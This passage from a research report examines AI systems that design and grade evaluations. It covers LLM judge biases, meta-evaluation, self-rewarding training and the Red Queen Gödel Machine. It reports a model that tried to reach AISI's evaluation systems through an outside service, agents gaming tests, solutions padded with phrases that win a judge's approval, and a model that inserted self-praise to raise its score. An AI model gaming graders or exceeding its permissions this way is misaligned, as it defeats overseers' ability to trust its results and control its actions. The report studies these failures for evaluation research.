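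Investigators also have to check whether the task can be solved. For each task, SpecBench includes a reference program that passes both the visible and hidden tests, so impossible requirements can't explain why an agent games the tests. A configuration error made one of AISI's cyber evaluations unsolvable. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. No honest attempt could have succeeded, but the attack was still outside the rules.

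## Can AI systems write and grade evaluations well?

Writing a test and grading the answers take different skills. A teacher who recognises a good essay may still set questions that every student answers equally well. An AI system that takes over its own evaluation needs both skills, but most published evidence concerns only grading.

### Designing an evaluation from scratch

For METR's November 2026 update on time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. Yet METR calls recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

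These results are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard of quality. A design can be competent and still be of no use to METR, perhaps because METR already has a better test of the same thing. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, similarly distinguishes promising work from usable work. Either way, models have improved at this task within a year but can't yet supply METR with evaluations.

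A count of zero means more after more attempts. If a model produced ten designs and none was useful, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. After 30 failures, the limit would be about 10%. The staff's standards matter too, since people also have many ideas for evaluations that turn out not to be useful. Having staff judge a mix of AI and human proposals without knowing which were which would show how far behind the models are.

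This may be hard for models partly because they get so little practice. A model in training can run its code against tests thousands of times, but someone has to read an idea for an evaluation to judge whether it's good. Chen and colleagues also distinguish verifying an answer from the earlier problem of choosing what to evaluate, a choice that METR's task includes.

### Writing the questions

Writing individual questions is a smaller job, and models can already do much of it under supervision. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how well AI models judge philosophical arguments. Each item pairs a short position text with a critique of it, and human experts rate the critique. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques.

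To find difficult items, the researchers generated many critiques, had their best AI judges rate them, and looked for ones on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. People made the final selection and supplied the ratings, so the models' ratings never determined what counted as a correct answer.

Choosing questions on which judges disagree is an efficient way to find hard ones, but it can distort comparisons between judges. Suppose two judges each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those questions is 50%. A third judge who is equally accurate overall, but whose mistakes are independent of theirs, would still score 80% on those questions and look much better than the other two.

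Cooper and colleagues also warn that the AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. A model could therefore do well on the dataset by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument.

One could check an AI-written test by seeing whether it ranks models in the same order as a human-written one. This check is useful, but it can miss a bad answer key. Suppose an AI writes 100 questions and gets the official answer wrong on 20 of them. Four models would score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% with a correct key, and each does equally well on the sound and the faulty questions. If none of them repeats the AI's mistakes, the faulty key lowers their scores to 40%, 48%, 56% and 64%, but their order stays correct. A fifth model that repeats all the AI's mistakes and solves 60% of the sound questions would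 score 68%, the highest of all, with only 48 correct answers.

In a self-improving system, the fifth model could easily be the author or a closely related model. A small manual check would help a lot. Someone who worked through 20 randomly chosen questions would have a 99% chance of encountering at least one with a wrong official answer, though they would also have to notice the error.

### What an AI judge does

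An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with instructions for grading. Its prompt contains the task, one or two answers and often a rubric. It either scores a single answer or picks the better of two. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) concludes from earlier research that judges are better at comparing two answers than at scoring one on an absolute scale, and that they can be used for screening in some settings.

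Chen and colleagues distinguish a judge from a *verifier*, an evaluator with some guarantee of correctness, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their survey, self-improvement was strongest where the evaluator was a verifier and weakest where systems relied on their own assessments of their work. They also discuss an influential finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse when they try. But many tasks, including most writing and much research, have no verifier, so the accuracy of judges matters a lot.

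### What 80% agreement can hide

Researchers usually measure a judge by how often its verdicts match people's. Suppose people have labelled 100 answers, 80 as good and 20 as bad. These three invented judges all agree with 80 of the 100 labels:

| Judge | Good answers approved | Bad answers rejected | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0 |
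| Lenient | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Strict | 62 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80% | 0.52 |

The first judge might as well not read the answers. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance is what a judge would get by assigning the same numbers of approvals and rejections at random. The lenient judge approves 80 answers and rejects 20, so its expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and its kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means it always agrees with people.

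A developer still can't predict from kappa alone how well a judge will perform when the mix of answers changes. Most changes that a self-improving system proposes may be bad. If only ten of 100 proposals are good, the lenient judge will approve about nine good ones and 45 bad ones. Even the strict judge, which catches 90% of bad answers, will approve about eight good ones and nine bad ones. A developer therefore needs the judge's error rates for good and bad answers separately, and an estimate of how many of each it will grade.

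### Position, length and authorship

Judges also make systematic mistakes. The best-known ones concern the order of the answers, their length and who wrote them.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured the first two by comparing AI judges with human annotators in several languages. The judges compared pairs of answers for overall quality, seeing each pair in both orders. They reached the same verdict both times in only 70.3% of comparisons, picked whichever answer came first in 16.4%, and picked whichever came second in 5.4%. The preference for the first answer appeared on every criterion and in every language.

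Asking the judge to compare the two answers in both orders, and counting it as a tie if the verdict changes, removes most of the position bias but doubles the number of calls to the judge. It doesn't reduce bias toward longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may really be better. *PRIMEAPE* looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as equally good. When the judge still picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The judges included small and older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the best current models may do better. Some small models, including Qwen2.5-7B, favoured longer answers slightly less than people did.

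A preference this large could defeat the confidence tests that some self-improving systems use. Suppose a new version of an agent writes longer answers that are no better, and the judge prefers each longer answer with a probability of 68.7%. A test that requires 15 wins out of 20 would accept the new version about 37% of the time, compared with 2% if the judge were unbiased. Answers could then get wordier with each new version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests adjusting scores for length or adding a penalty for unnecessary length to the rubric. But a crude penalty would also lower the scores of answers that are long because they are thorough.

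The third bias is a judge's preference for its own output, which Epoch AI also observed when it tried to automate its work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this bias is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. For example, if a judge picks its own answer in 65% of comparisons and people pick that answer in 58%, only the seven-point difference is evidence of bias. Without the human figure, one might compare the 65% with an even split and put the bias at 15 points.

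*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that grade images as well as text also tended to give their own responses higher scores, and that length affected them even more than position did. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives typical sizes of 5–15% for position bias, 10–20% for length bias and 10–25% for a preference for the judge's own model family, but these ranges are only a rough guide because they come from many different set-ups.

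Developers can hide the names of the models that wrote the answers. This should help, since *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges that assess identical text differently depending on whether it carries a famous model's name. But a model may favour its own style even without seeing a name. A study of literary translation that Chen and colleagues cite found that models revising a draft moved it towards their own usual style instead of correcting its errors. A judge from the same model family could easily mistake such a revision for an improvement.

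Using a judge from another model family is therefore a sensible but incomplete precaution. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that judges can also favour particular families. Any two judges may also share more general weaknesses, such as rewarding a confident tone when the content is wrong.

### Grading philosophical arguments

In METR's November update, models also scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The task very probably used the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, which METR (2026) had used as one of five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

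The dataset concerns what Cooper and colleagues call *conceptual questions*. These are questions for which nobody has the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. For example, experts may never agree on whether utilitarianism is correct, but they can often agree that a particular objection to it is good. This agreement makes it possible to test judgement on questions without known answers.

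One item in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim implicitly, since calling a moral belief true endorses it. Three human raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0 to 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95 to 1.

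Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. The critique correctly concludes that the argument fails, but gives the wrong reason. *BiasScope* lists this as a known bias, in which a judge checks the conclusion and overlooks faulty reasoning.

To turn such ratings into a score for the judge, researchers compare them with a reference rater's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which Δ means the absolute difference between the two raters:

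loss = 0.5 × Δ(overall) + 0.2 × Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 × Δ(clarity) + 0.1 × Δ(correctness) + 0.05 × Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 × Δ(single issue)

*Centrality* is how important the disputed point is to the position, and *strength* is how successfully the critique attacks it. *Dead weight* is the share of the critique that is irrelevant, and *single issue* is how closely the critique keeps to one objection. If the reference rater finds a critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity ratings count.

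If Opus 4 also gave the bad critique 0.9 overall and agreed with the reference on everything else, its loss would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The other two human raters had losses of 0.02 and 0.045 on the same critique. This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes, so the typical gap is much smaller.

The formula multiplies centrality by strength because people divide the same fault differently between the two ratings. For example, two experts rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which people can vote for several candidates. One gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and the other gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both experts gave the critique 0.35 overall. Comparing only the strength ratings would have overstated how much the experts disagreed.

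Cooper and colleagues found that the more capable 2025 models were generally better at this task, but that reasoning at length before answering didn't typically help. Giving a model more time to think may therefore do little to improve weak judgement, although newer models could behave differently.

Whether models are "worse than people" here also depends on which people they are compared with. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and served as the main reference, so a model's score largely measures how well it agrees with one person. The other raters discussed their biggest disagreements with Cooper and may have picked up conventions that the written rubric doesn't fully explain. Outside philosophers who had only the rubric would be a fairer comparison for the models.

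### Testing the judge

Testing an evaluator against trusted labels is called *meta-evaluation*. Researchers collect answers of varying quality, have people label them, and hide the labels from the evaluator. They then compare the evaluator's verdicts with the labels, preferably for each type of answer separately. Both *PRIMEAPE* and the argument dataset are meta-evaluations.

One test that needs no labels is to change something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and check whether the verdict stays the same. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) objects that this test can't distinguish a biased verdict from one that is simply wrong. For example, a judge that treats every fourth year as a leap year will fail a correct leap-year program whichever order the answers are in, so its verdicts will look consistent.

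Labelled cases can reveal that mistake only if they include enough bad answers. In the earlier example, the lenient judge rejected 10 of 20 bad answers. With so few cases, its true rejection rate for bad answers could be from about 30% to 70%, and the 80 good answers don't narrow that range. If bad answers are rare, researchers should collect more of them and then correct for the altered mix.

Mistakes in the labels also limit what an agreement rate can show about an AI judge. Suppose an expert labels 100 answers as good or bad and gets 85 right, and the judge agrees with 80 of the labels. If the judge disagrees with all 15 of the expert's mistakes, it grades 95 answers correctly. If it repeats all 15, it grades only 65 correctly. The same agreement rate can therefore belong to a judge much better or much worse than the expert.

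Several experts can narrow this range. If three experts are each right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. But people with the same training often make the same mistakes, and a vote doesn't remove those. Discussion may help more, because it can show that one rater overlooked something. Cooper and colleagues let raters add a revised rating after discussion but always keep the original, so others can see how much the rating changed.

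Cooper also rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. This is a good way to find mistakes, but it misses those that the AI judges share. If 100 of the human ratings were wrong and the AI judges shared 40 of those errors, rechecking every disagreement could correct at most 60. The judges' errors on the other 40 would still count as correct, making the judges look more accurate than they are. Rechecking a random sample as well would give an estimate of the shared errors.

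People disagree too much about some kinds of work for a high agreement rate to be possible. For example, the NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, a program that rejects everything will match a committee's decisions 75% of the time, about as often as a second committee does. Agreement with past decisions is therefore weak evidence that an AI can review papers, which helps explain why Stanford's automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own.

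Meta-evaluation is even harder when people can't tell which answer is better. Yang and colleagues expect human feedback to become less informative as models approach or exceed human ability in a field. Researchers can partly get around this by planting errors in work they have good reason to trust, because they then know where the errors are even if an expert reader would miss them. This shows whether a judge can find the kinds of mistakes people think of planting, but a very capable system may make other kinds.

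## What happens when the evaluator is rewritten along with the system?

Researchers can check an AI judge against human labels, but the result applies only to the version they checked. The simplest system that keeps changing its judge is a language model that grades its own answers and trains on the grades, because every update to the model also changes the evaluator.

### Self-rewarding training

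Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the program averages the grades.
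4. Training makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring answer and less likely to write the lowest-scoring one.

After one such round, the new model won 55.5% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 11.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge. After the second round, the newer model won 47.7% of comparisons with its own predecessor and lost 12.5%. Grading also improved slightly over the two rounds, as the model's agreement with human rankings of paired answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The human-labelled grading examples had initially raised agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

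The average answer also more than doubled in length, which may have improved the model's results with an AI judge. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the human judges, who were the researchers themselves, preferred the later versions too. The model improved little at mathematics and logic. Yuan and colleagues ran only three training rounds and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

Other early results were encouraging. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes a follow-up, meta-rewarding, which trains the model's grading as well as its answers and improved both more effectively. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) had a small model write, solve and grade its own practice problems, and reported an 8% improvement on integration problems. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of images and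 text for four rounds. Its scores on outside benchmarks rose by about 10% in the first round and 3% in each later one, which is decent evidence that a judge can improve without new human labels.

### What happens when training continues

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems. The current version of the model also judged each solution by answering the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was higher the more probable a "Yes" was. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true answers. But when training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

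Changes to the evaluator may not explain the collapse, since a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing one in the shorter runs. With two other frozen judges, accuracy rose to a peak and then declined, as is typical of overoptimisation. Averaging four judges' verdicts didn't prevent the collapse either, but giving the judge the true answer in 1% of its prompts largely did.

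Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can move from the truth, using an answer key that neither the model nor the judge ever saw. Two rounds of self-graded training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The same training with true answers as the reward didn't inflate the judge's verdicts. The difference between the two shares follows from the judge's error rates:

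gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can reach 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. With normal reasoning, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The larger gap came from a model working on problems it mostly got wrong, which is a real concern for systems meant to push past their current abilities. High starting accuracy doesn't fully protect against a large gap, since Rentschler and Roberts' model lost accuracy it had already gained.

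Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes. Even when judges from three families all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. This method requires that the judge can solve the problem and that a program can compare the answers exactly, so it wouldn't work for grading a research paper.

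*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in training that rewards a model for being confident or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If a model gives the same answer in six of ten attempts at a problem, a majority reward makes that answer more common whether it is right or wrong. The researchers also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward. Training changed whether the model's main answer was right for only three of the problems. Even with their most stable settings, majority-vote training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse, so the method may still be useful for limited adaptation.

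A partial check can help when a full answer key isn't available. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to insert praise for its own work into its predictions, which raised its score from an AI judge. The developers then based part of the reward on a rule-based check that praise couldn't affect.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* changes the evaluator deliberately, but only at set times. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their surroundings keep changing. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) presents the system as a way past the limits of a fixed test, which "becomes a ceiling the agent cannot climb past".

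The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine and keeps its archive and its use of clade metaproductivity to choose parents. Each entry in the archive is a workspace with several agents in it. In the paper-writing experiment, these are a writer, a reviewer that decides whether papers deserve acceptance, and a meta-agent that, as in a hyperagent, can rewrite the whole workspace. The search then runs in *epochs*:

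1. The program freezes a copy of the current reviewer. This copy judges papers by every writer in the archive until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agents create new workspaces, some of which contain new reviewers. The program tests these reviewers on a ground-truth anchor, a set of human-written papers with known accept-or-reject decisions.
3. At a checkpoint, the program compares the current reviewer with its challengers on the anchor. The current one keeps its place in a tie.
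4. If a challenger wins, the program freezes it for the next epoch and erases every result that depended on the old reviewer.

The search keeps results on the anchor when the reviewer changes, because they don't depend on which reviewer was in use. Suppose a workspace's own reviewer got 40 of 50 anchor papers right, and the frozen reviewer accepted 27 of 30 papers by the workspace's writer. The search pools these results into a success rate of 67 out of 80, or 84%. A stricter reviewer then replaces the frozen one and accepts only 12 of 30 new papers. The search erases the old reviewer's verdicts, so the workspace scores 52 out of 80, or 65%. If the search had kept them, the workspace would score 79 out of 110, or 72%, and part of its rank would still come from a reviewer that the system had rejected.

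In the main experiments, checkpoints come when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. This schedule limits the work, because the program may have to reprocess all existing records at each checkpoint. Over a run of 12,288 evaluations, it reprocesses at most about 16,000 records in total, compared with about 750,000 for a checkpoint every 100 evaluations. But the schedule also makes later epochs long. A reviewer that takes over at evaluation 4,096 stays in place for at least another 4,096 evaluations, which gives the search plenty of time to find writers that exploit the reviewer's weaknesses.

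Replacing the reviewer did help in a smaller experiment. When the reviewer never changed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the final writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search. That reviewer was right on 78% of the anchor papers. With replacement, the system found a reviewer that was right on 91% (52 of 57).

### Choosing the next evaluator

The program ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of accuracy called *best-belief*:

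best-belief = I⁻¹(ε; 1 + S, 1 + F)

S and F are the numbers of anchor cases the evaluator got right and wrong, and ε is 0.05. The function I⁻¹ gives a quantile of the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. If every possible accuracy was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is above the best-belief. Here are three invented reviewers:

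| Reviewer | Anchor cases right | Accuracy | Best-belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reviewer | 80 of 100 | 80% | 73% |
| Challenger with few tests | 9 of 10 | 90% | 64% |
| Challenger with many tests | 90 of 100 | 90% | 84% |

The challenger that got 90 of 100 right replaces the current reviewer, but the one that got nine of ten right doesn't, because its accuracy could easily be luck.

A replacement can still be a mistake. If each estimate is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, then:

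accuracy of new evaluator ≥ accuracy of old evaluator − 2η

The factor of two appears because the estimate for the old evaluator can be too low while the estimate for the new one is too high. If η = 0.02, an old reviewer with a true accuracy of 80% could have an estimate of 78%, and a challenger with a true accuracy just above 76% could have an estimate slightly above 78%. The challenger would then replace the old reviewer, and true accuracy would fall by almost four points.

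Ten such replacements could in theory lower accuracy by 40 points, but whether losses can add up depends on whether the program updates its estimates. If it never changes an evaluator's estimate, every winner must have a higher estimate than the one before. The last evaluator's estimate is then above the first one's, so its true accuracy can be at most four points lower, however many replacements there were. If the program re-estimates the current evaluator's accuracy at every checkpoint, that estimate can drop and allow a weaker challenger to win, and this can happen repeatedly. Keeping old evaluators in the competition would prevent a long decline, because the winner is always within 2η of the best candidate.

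The real system falls between these cases, because its estimates change as evaluators take more anchor tests. In one coding run, the system replaced the reviewer 11 times but used only eight different reviewers, so it must have brought back at least one that it had replaced. That couldn't happen if the estimates never changed.

An η of 0.02 is also optimistic for a small anchor, because best-belief is deliberately low. For the reviewer with 80 of 100 correct, it is about seven points below the observed accuracy. This matters less if all candidates have taken the same tests, because best-belief then ranks them by their number of correct answers. But the bound covers only accuracy on the anchor, so an evaluator could get better there and worse at judging the work the system now produces.

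### Results in coding

The main baseline is a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose search uses a fixed evaluator:

| Task | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Fixed-evaluator baseline | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | 82.1% passed | 75.0% passed | 28 tasks |
| Polyglot, shorter coding exercises | 71.7% passed | 69.9% passed | 166 tasks |
| Proof writing | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 | 20 problems, three AI graders |
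| Paper writing | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% accepted | 100 papers, four AI reviewers |

On DeepSWE, one coder passed 23 tasks and the other passed 21. If two coders each had a 79% chance of passing any given task, the first would beat the second by at least two tasks about 31% of the time. On Polyglot, the coders passed 119 and 116 tasks. Both coders on DeepSWE used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and both scored higher than the 68.8% the model achieved in an ordinary scaffold. The search as a whole therefore seems to have helped, but there is little evidence that changing the evaluator did.

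The code reviewers' record adds to this doubt. Ordinary software tests guided the coder, and the reviewer added a score for each patch (a proposed code change). The system had replaced the reviewer three times before it found the winning coder. Over the whole search, those three reviewers accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The reviewers' written comments or the edits to shared code may still have contributed.

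A later reviewer was better at telling good patches from bad. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches and 47% of the passing ones, while the earlier reviewer accepted 85% and 89%. The later reviewer could be useful for ranking coders, since it is more than twice as likely to accept a good patch as a bad one, but a team that used it to approve code would reject more than half of its correct patches.

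### Results in mathematical proofs

The proof grader starts with a short instruction to assign one of four labels. The search turned this into a procedure that lists the steps a proof needs, then checks whether the student proved them. A complete proof gets 7 points, one with a minor gap gets 6, substantial progress gets 1 and anything else gets 0. A later revision added an instruction to accept proofs that differ from the reference solution.

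The grader is anchored to human grades. In an experiment on 548 human-graded proofs, the full system's grader matched the human grade exactly on 67.3% of them. Two versions that never replaced the evaluator reached 65.7% and 56.0%. Each figure is uncertain by about ten points in either direction because the proofs came from only 20 problems. The full system nearly tied with the better of the two versions, so these results don't establish that replacing the evaluator produces better graders. In the main experiment, the system's grader did beat the baseline's on held-out proofs, at a third of the search cost.

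No human graded the final proofs written by the system's prover agent. The prover's average score of 4.33 includes marks from the grader that developed alongside it. Without that grader's marks, the average is 4.03, still above the baseline's 3.60 but about level with the 4.08 of an existing hand-designed prover.

The individual marks suggest that the prover had partly adapted to its own grader, though the sample is small. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the other two gave full marks to eight and nine. All three graders gave full marks to 11 of the hand-designed prover's 20 proofs.

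### Results in paper writing

The paper-writing result is much larger. The best writer had 40.5% of its papers accepted, 1.86 times the baseline's rate. Finding it took about five times as many search tokens (the units of text that models process) as the baseline, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8% with about as many tokens as the baseline. Leaving out the system's own reviewer reduces the best writer's advantage only slightly, to 1.7 times, so the advantage doesn't come only from suiting the reviewer it developed with.

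All four reviewers on the panel ran on the same language model, GPT-5.5, with different instructions and code. They may share weaknesses that the writer learned to exploit, as the judges in Zhou's experiments did across three model families. The best writer's acceptance rate ranged from 5% to 86% depending on the reviewer, so the average is hard to interpret. The results suggest that the papers became much more acceptable to this kind of reviewer, but no human experts read them to judge whether they had become better research.

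#### Punishing leniency towards AI-written papers

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written papers in a test set but between 64% and 86% of the AI-written ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine tries to correct this bias with an *adversarial pool*. When a new reviewer takes over, the program collects the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. Future reviewers then earn credit for rejecting them:

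reviewer's score = ½ × share of good human papers accepted + ¼ × share of weak human papers rejected + ¼ × share of pool papers rejected

"Good" papers are those the conference accepted, and "weak" papers are those it rejected. Suppose one reviewer accepts 90% of the good papers and rejects 80% of the weak ones, but rejects only 20% of the pool. It scores (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.70. A second reviewer gets 80% on all three and scores higher, at 0.80, although it is less accurate on the human-written papers.

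In the experiment, the search selected a reviewer instructed to demand a clear contribution and supporting evidence, and not to be swayed by fluent writing. It accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the system's own writers. It was 80% accurate on human-written papers, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* treats the similar acceptance rates as a sign that the reviewer is now equally strict with both groups. That follows only if the two groups of papers are equally good. A conference had accepted half of the human papers in the dataset, and if far fewer of the AI papers deserved acceptance, a rate of 31% would still be lenient. Every paper in the pool also counts as one that a reviewer should reject, although nobody has checked whether some are good. This is a reasonable way to counter a known bias, but it could also teach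 reviewers to reject papers for sounding AI-written.

The pool also weakens the mathematical guarantee. The pool changes with each replacement, so the bound needs another term for how much the scoring rule has changed.

### What stays fixed

The meta-agent in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* can change a great deal, including its own instructions and the reviewer's entire method, but not the anchor's labels, the division of the data into training and test sets, or the program that records the scores. It also never receives the results that determine which agents survive. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" self-improvement for systems that change their own criteria without any fixed external anchor, so by their definition this system is still bounded.

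The post *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), from Cambridge MLSys, the lab behind the system, argues that evaluations should improve automatically to keep up with the systems they judge. The experiments support the narrower claim that an evaluator can improve automatically as long as people supply trustworthy cases to test it on. A poor set of cases would let the evaluator drift. Even with a good set, an evaluator chosen for agreeing with past conference decisions will tend to reproduce the mistakes in those decisions.

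The anchor also covers only the evaluators. The writer and the prover have no ground truth, so they depend on a reviewer or grader whose accuracy people measured on other work. The reviewer's accuracy was measured on human-written papers, but in the search it judges AI-written ones. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a fixed judge that agrees less and less with people because the cases it sees have changed. Freezing the reviewer for an epoch keeps the scoring rule constant, but its accuracy can still fall because the writers keep changing. Rewriting the grading instructions brings a similar risk. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that a deliberately altered rubric could shift a judge's preferences on other material without reducing accuracy on a benchmark.

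Other systems leave different parts fixed:

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The model that both answers and grades | The grading instructions and the model that writes prompts |
| Rentschler and Roberts | The model that both answers and grades | The question put to the judge and, in the stable runs, some true answers |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | The model that makes predictions | A rule-based check on part of the reward |
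| *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* | The workers, their evaluators and the meta-agent | The anchor, the data splits, the scoring program and the replacement rule |

Fixed grading instructions offer weaker protection than known correct answers or rule-based checks, because the model that interprets the instructions keeps changing. Training can't alter what counts as correct under the other two methods.

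Several related systems train the evaluator together with the model it evaluates. In EvoRubrics, one model writes rubrics and competes with the model that the rubrics grade. SCORE uses the same weights for the evaluator and the solver, which makes it similar to self-rewarding training. CURE improves a coding model alongside another that writes tests for its programs. The system most similar to the Red Queen Gödel Machine improves an agent's skills together with the metrics that score them, and checks the metrics against ground truth.

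R-Zero has one model write problems for another to solve. The problem writer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% sure of its answer, and the solver's majority answer counts as correct. The problems can become harder without people writing new ones, but if the solver makes the same mistake most of the time, that mistake counts as correct. He et al. think that evaluators outside the model, such as compilers and proof checkers, have better long-term prospects because they don't become less reliable as the model improves.

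## How can scores be compared after the evaluator has changed?

A score can rise because the system has improved, because the evaluator has become more lenient, or because the new tasks are easier. If a developer replaces the system and the evaluator at the same time, a single number mixes all of these effects. Separating them takes scores for both systems under both evaluators, as in this invented example:

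| | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Change for the same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| New system | 62 | 75 | +13 |
| Gain under the same evaluator | +2 | +5 | |

The developer's reported scores rise 15 points, from 60 to 75, but the old system, which hasn't changed, scores 10 points higher under the new evaluator than under the old one. Those 10 points are evaluator drift, and the other five are the new system's advantage under the new evaluator. One could equally split the 15 points into a gain of 2 under the old evaluator and a drift of 13 for the new system.

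The gains of 2 and 5 differ because the evaluators reward different things. Suppose there are 100 tasks. The old evaluator gives a point only for finished work, while the new one also gives a point for nearly finished work. The old system finishes 60 tasks and nearly finishes 10, and the new system finishes 62 and nearly finishes 13. The scores therefore rise from 60 to 62 under the old evaluator and from 70 to 75 under the new one. Both gains are correct, and which one matters depends on whether nearly finished work is useful. If the new evaluator instead repaired a known fault, such as the leap-year tests, the gain of 5 would be the better estimate. If the evaluator and the system developed in the same loop, the extra three points might only mean that the system has adapted to the new evaluator's quirks. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how agents adapt to their evaluators, warns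 that good calibration doesn't prevent such adaptation.

### Rescoring old systems

The most direct way to compare scores is to score the old system with the new evaluator. If only the grading has changed, the developer can regrade the old system's saved outputs. If the tasks have changed, the developer has to run the old system again on the new tasks.

METR had to rerun models when it revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The remaining models had been so far behind the best models of their time that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

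METR also changed its evaluation software, so it ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. These are their 50% time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

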